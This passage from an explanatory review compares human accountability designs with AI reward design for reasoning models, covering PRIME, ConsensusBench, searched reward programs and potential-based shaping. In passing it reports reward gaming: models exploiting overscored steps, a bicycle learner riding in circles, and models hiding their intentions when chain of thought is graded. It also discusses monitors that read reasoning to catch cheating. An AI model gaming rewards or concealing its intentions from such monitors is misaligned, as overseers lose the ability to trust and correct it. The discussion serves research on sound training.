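If the scorer gives the line 5x = 6x − 14 a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the line earns 0.05 × log(0.6/0.3) = +0.035. If the scorer gives the faulty line 5x = 6x − 7 a probability of 0.1 and the reference gives it 0.4, that line earns 0.05 × log(0.1/0.4) = −0.069. PRIME adds these rewards to the ordinary reward for a right answer.

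The scorer keeps learning from the model's latest attempts, which Cui and colleagues found essential. A scorer they trained beforehand on extra solutions did worse. A fixed scorer is vulnerable to over-optimization, but this one can stop rewarding a trick once solutions that use it start to fail.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on mathematics and programming. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0 per cent on seven tests, compared with 36.9 per cent for training on answers alone. PRIME had already reached 36.8 per cent after 80 steps. It learned faster, but training on answers alone might catch up with more steps.

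Training checks only the total for each solution, so nothing ensures that a low-scoring line contains the mistake. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that rewards of this kind may work less well on unfamiliar text, possibly because they rely on superficial features of wording. They also inherit the faults of the answer check. If muddled solutions often reach the right answer, the scorer will learn to give muddled reasoning high scores.

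*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes another fix for unreliable step scores. Summing the scores of later steps also sums the grader's errors, and a model can exploit any step that scores too highly. A method called PURE instead credits each step with the lowest score that follows, which a model can't raise by adding easy steps. It then adds the reward for the answer.

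### Choosing standards by what they produce

The tournament's process score rewarded behaviours that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years. Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) do something similar for mathematics in *ConsensusBench*. They collected correct solutions to each problem from five models, used a language model to find the intermediate results that the solutions shared, and dropped the trivial ones. In the algebra problem, the equation 5x = 6x − 14 might qualify, but the choice to call the numerator x probably would not. A program then checks what share of these results a new solution contains, whatever route it takes to reach them.

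The shared results predict success only moderately. For a model that had no part in building the list, a random correct solution covered the list better than a random incorrect one 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For the models that helped build it, the figure was between 66 and 77 per cent.

Yan and colleagues combine coverage with the answer in three ways. One is the equal-weight sum. They worry that it could tempt a model to put off answering and collect more intermediate results. Another therefore takes the larger of the two scores:

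R = max(answer, coverage).

A right answer always gets 1, and coverage matters only when the answer is wrong. But a wrong answer that covers every shared result also gets 1, so this formula does not always score a right answer above a wrong one. The remaining version is a curriculum, based on the idea that matching shared results is easier for a model than reaching the answer. They report that rewarding shared results beat comparable training on answers alone across their tests.

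Ahmadi and colleagues used a stricter test to choose standards. Over five rounds, a language model wrote 50 small reward programs. The researchers trained a model with each program for 500 steps, alongside fixed rewards for format and correct answers, and ranked the programs by how well the resulting models performed. The ranking informed the next round.

They measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of all questions it gets right. The fixed rewards alone produced 0.609, and the best combination of discovered rewards produced 0.795. Five rewards drawn at random produced 0.047, so badly chosen additional rewards can outweigh a reward for right answers. The average program from the first round scored 0.596, slightly below the fixed rewards alone.

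The researchers ranked the programs on the same 1,319 questions they used to report results, which inflates the top scores. They retrained the best combination three times and got an average of 0.785, so its score was not due to one lucky run, but they tested those runs on the same questions.

Ahmadi and colleagues selected rewards by ranking them on what happened after training with each one. This avoids a problem in the tournament, where people rewarded for using methods associated with accuracy were not the most accurate group. Organizations can seldom select standards this way, because they would have to run a year of work under each one.

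### Step rewards that leave the goal alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to add step rewards without changing which behaviour is best. They studied shaping, which means giving a learner extra rewards on the way to a goal. These rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In one experiment from the time, a system learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalised for moving away, so it rode in circles.

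They proved that this cannot happen if the bonus for a step is

F = γ × Φ(situation after the step) − Φ(situation before it).

Φ, the potential, is any score for situations, and γ is the discount that training applies to later rewards. Riding in a circle returns the learner to the same situation, so it gains nothing. They also proved that any bonus of another form changes the best behaviour in some environments.

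For a language model, Φ could be a grader's estimate of the chance that a partial solution will end correctly. In an example with γ = 1, the potential is 0.5 before the first line. The guarantee here requires it to be 0 once the solution is finished.

| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 | Line 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential after the line, sound solution | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | |
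| Bonus | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Potential after the line, slip at line 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | |
| Bonus | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

Every solution gets the same total bonus of −0.5, however good its steps look. After training adds 1 for a right answer, the sound solution scores 0.5 and the faulty one −0.5, the same gap of 1 as without the bonuses. The grader can speed up learning by locating the error at line 4, but it cannot make a wrong answer worth more than a right one.

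This guarantee applies to the best possible behaviour and does not ensure that training will find it. It also preserves the faults of the outcome reward, so if cheating earns the most reward, it remains the best strategy. Shaping can help only if training credits individual steps. If the algorithm gives each solution a single number, as in the experiment by Palandye and colleagues, a bonus that is the same for every solution has no effect.

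None of the designs above uses this formula exactly. The closest test is by Cui and colleagues, who tried their scorer as a predictor of final reward, a role much like that of a potential, and found that the scorer worked better as a source of reward. Direct step rewards may therefore lead to more learning, but without the formula's guarantee.

### Which organizational designs have AI counterparts?

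| Design in organizations | Closest AI design | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Process and outcome count equally | Weighted sum at λ = 0.5 | Mixed |
| Process standards chosen because they predicted results | Shared intermediate results, reward programs chosen by testing, scores inferred from answers | Supportive, mostly in mathematics |
| Weights shift with the task | Gating | Partly supportive |
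| Results earn the reward, process is for audit only | Reward for checked results, with monitoring of ungraded reasoning | Missing |

AI researchers seem to have reached these designs independently of research on human accountability. The papers by Palandye, Gan and their colleagues cite machine-learning research. So does *VeriGate*, except for one case study of teachers assessing mathematical reasoning, which it cites for the point that rewarding only answers gives weak guidance. Cui, Yan, Ahmadi and their colleagues justify their methods by the cost of step labels, the scarcity of feedback or the difficulty of writing rewards by hand, not by how people respond to being judged.

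The AI results don't contradict the tournament, but they give no reason to treat equal weights as a safe default. The equal mixture fell between the pure rewards in one experiment and was indistinguishable from them in another. It also leaves out half of what the tournament's process score measured, which was whether an explanation helped other forecasters. A developer could measure something similar by showing a weaker model the reasoning without its final answer, and rewarding the reasoning if the weaker model's accuracy improves. Basing the reward on accuracy rather than the weaker model's approval would make it harder to earn by being persuasive.

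**Choosing standards for their results** has the best support, since three versions of it beat training on answers or fixed rewards alone. The AI versions also go further than the tournament, which kept the same list of behaviours all season, while PRIME revises its scorer throughout training.

Tetlock and Mellers would vary the weights by task, and Chang and colleagues would also vary them by how reliably a good process leads to good results. Gating instead shifts the weight when the answers no longer distinguish between attempts. The two rules can conflict because step graders are least reliable on the hard problems where all eight attempts fail.

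*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) comes closer to what Tetlock and Mellers had in mind. It varied the weight on reasoning steps and reported results for different kinds of logical problem. On abductive problems, training on answers alone left the model worse than before reinforcement learning, and a weight of 0.2 on reasoning steps was enough to recover the loss. Different tasks may need different weights, but a developer would still have to find them by testing. Nobody in these experiments used a measure of how well sound steps predict right answers to set the weights in advance.

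**Process for audit only.** OpenAI follows this pattern by leaving the chain of thought ungraded, a policy based on AI experiments in which models learned to hide their intentions. The experiments on mixed rewards suggest how much this policy reduces accuracy. Models trained on answers alone trailed the best alternative by 10 points in Palandye and colleagues' experiment, 4 in PRIME, and 1.6 to 3 in the two experiments that used gating. All of these alternatives score the text of the reasoning, which the policy forbids.

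Those losses were measured in small models on problems with checkable answers, and larger models may lose less. None of the experiments measured the possible benefit, that the reasoning would still reveal a plan to cheat. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without step scores, give both versions an opportunity to cheat, and count how often a monitor reading the reasoning catches the cheating.
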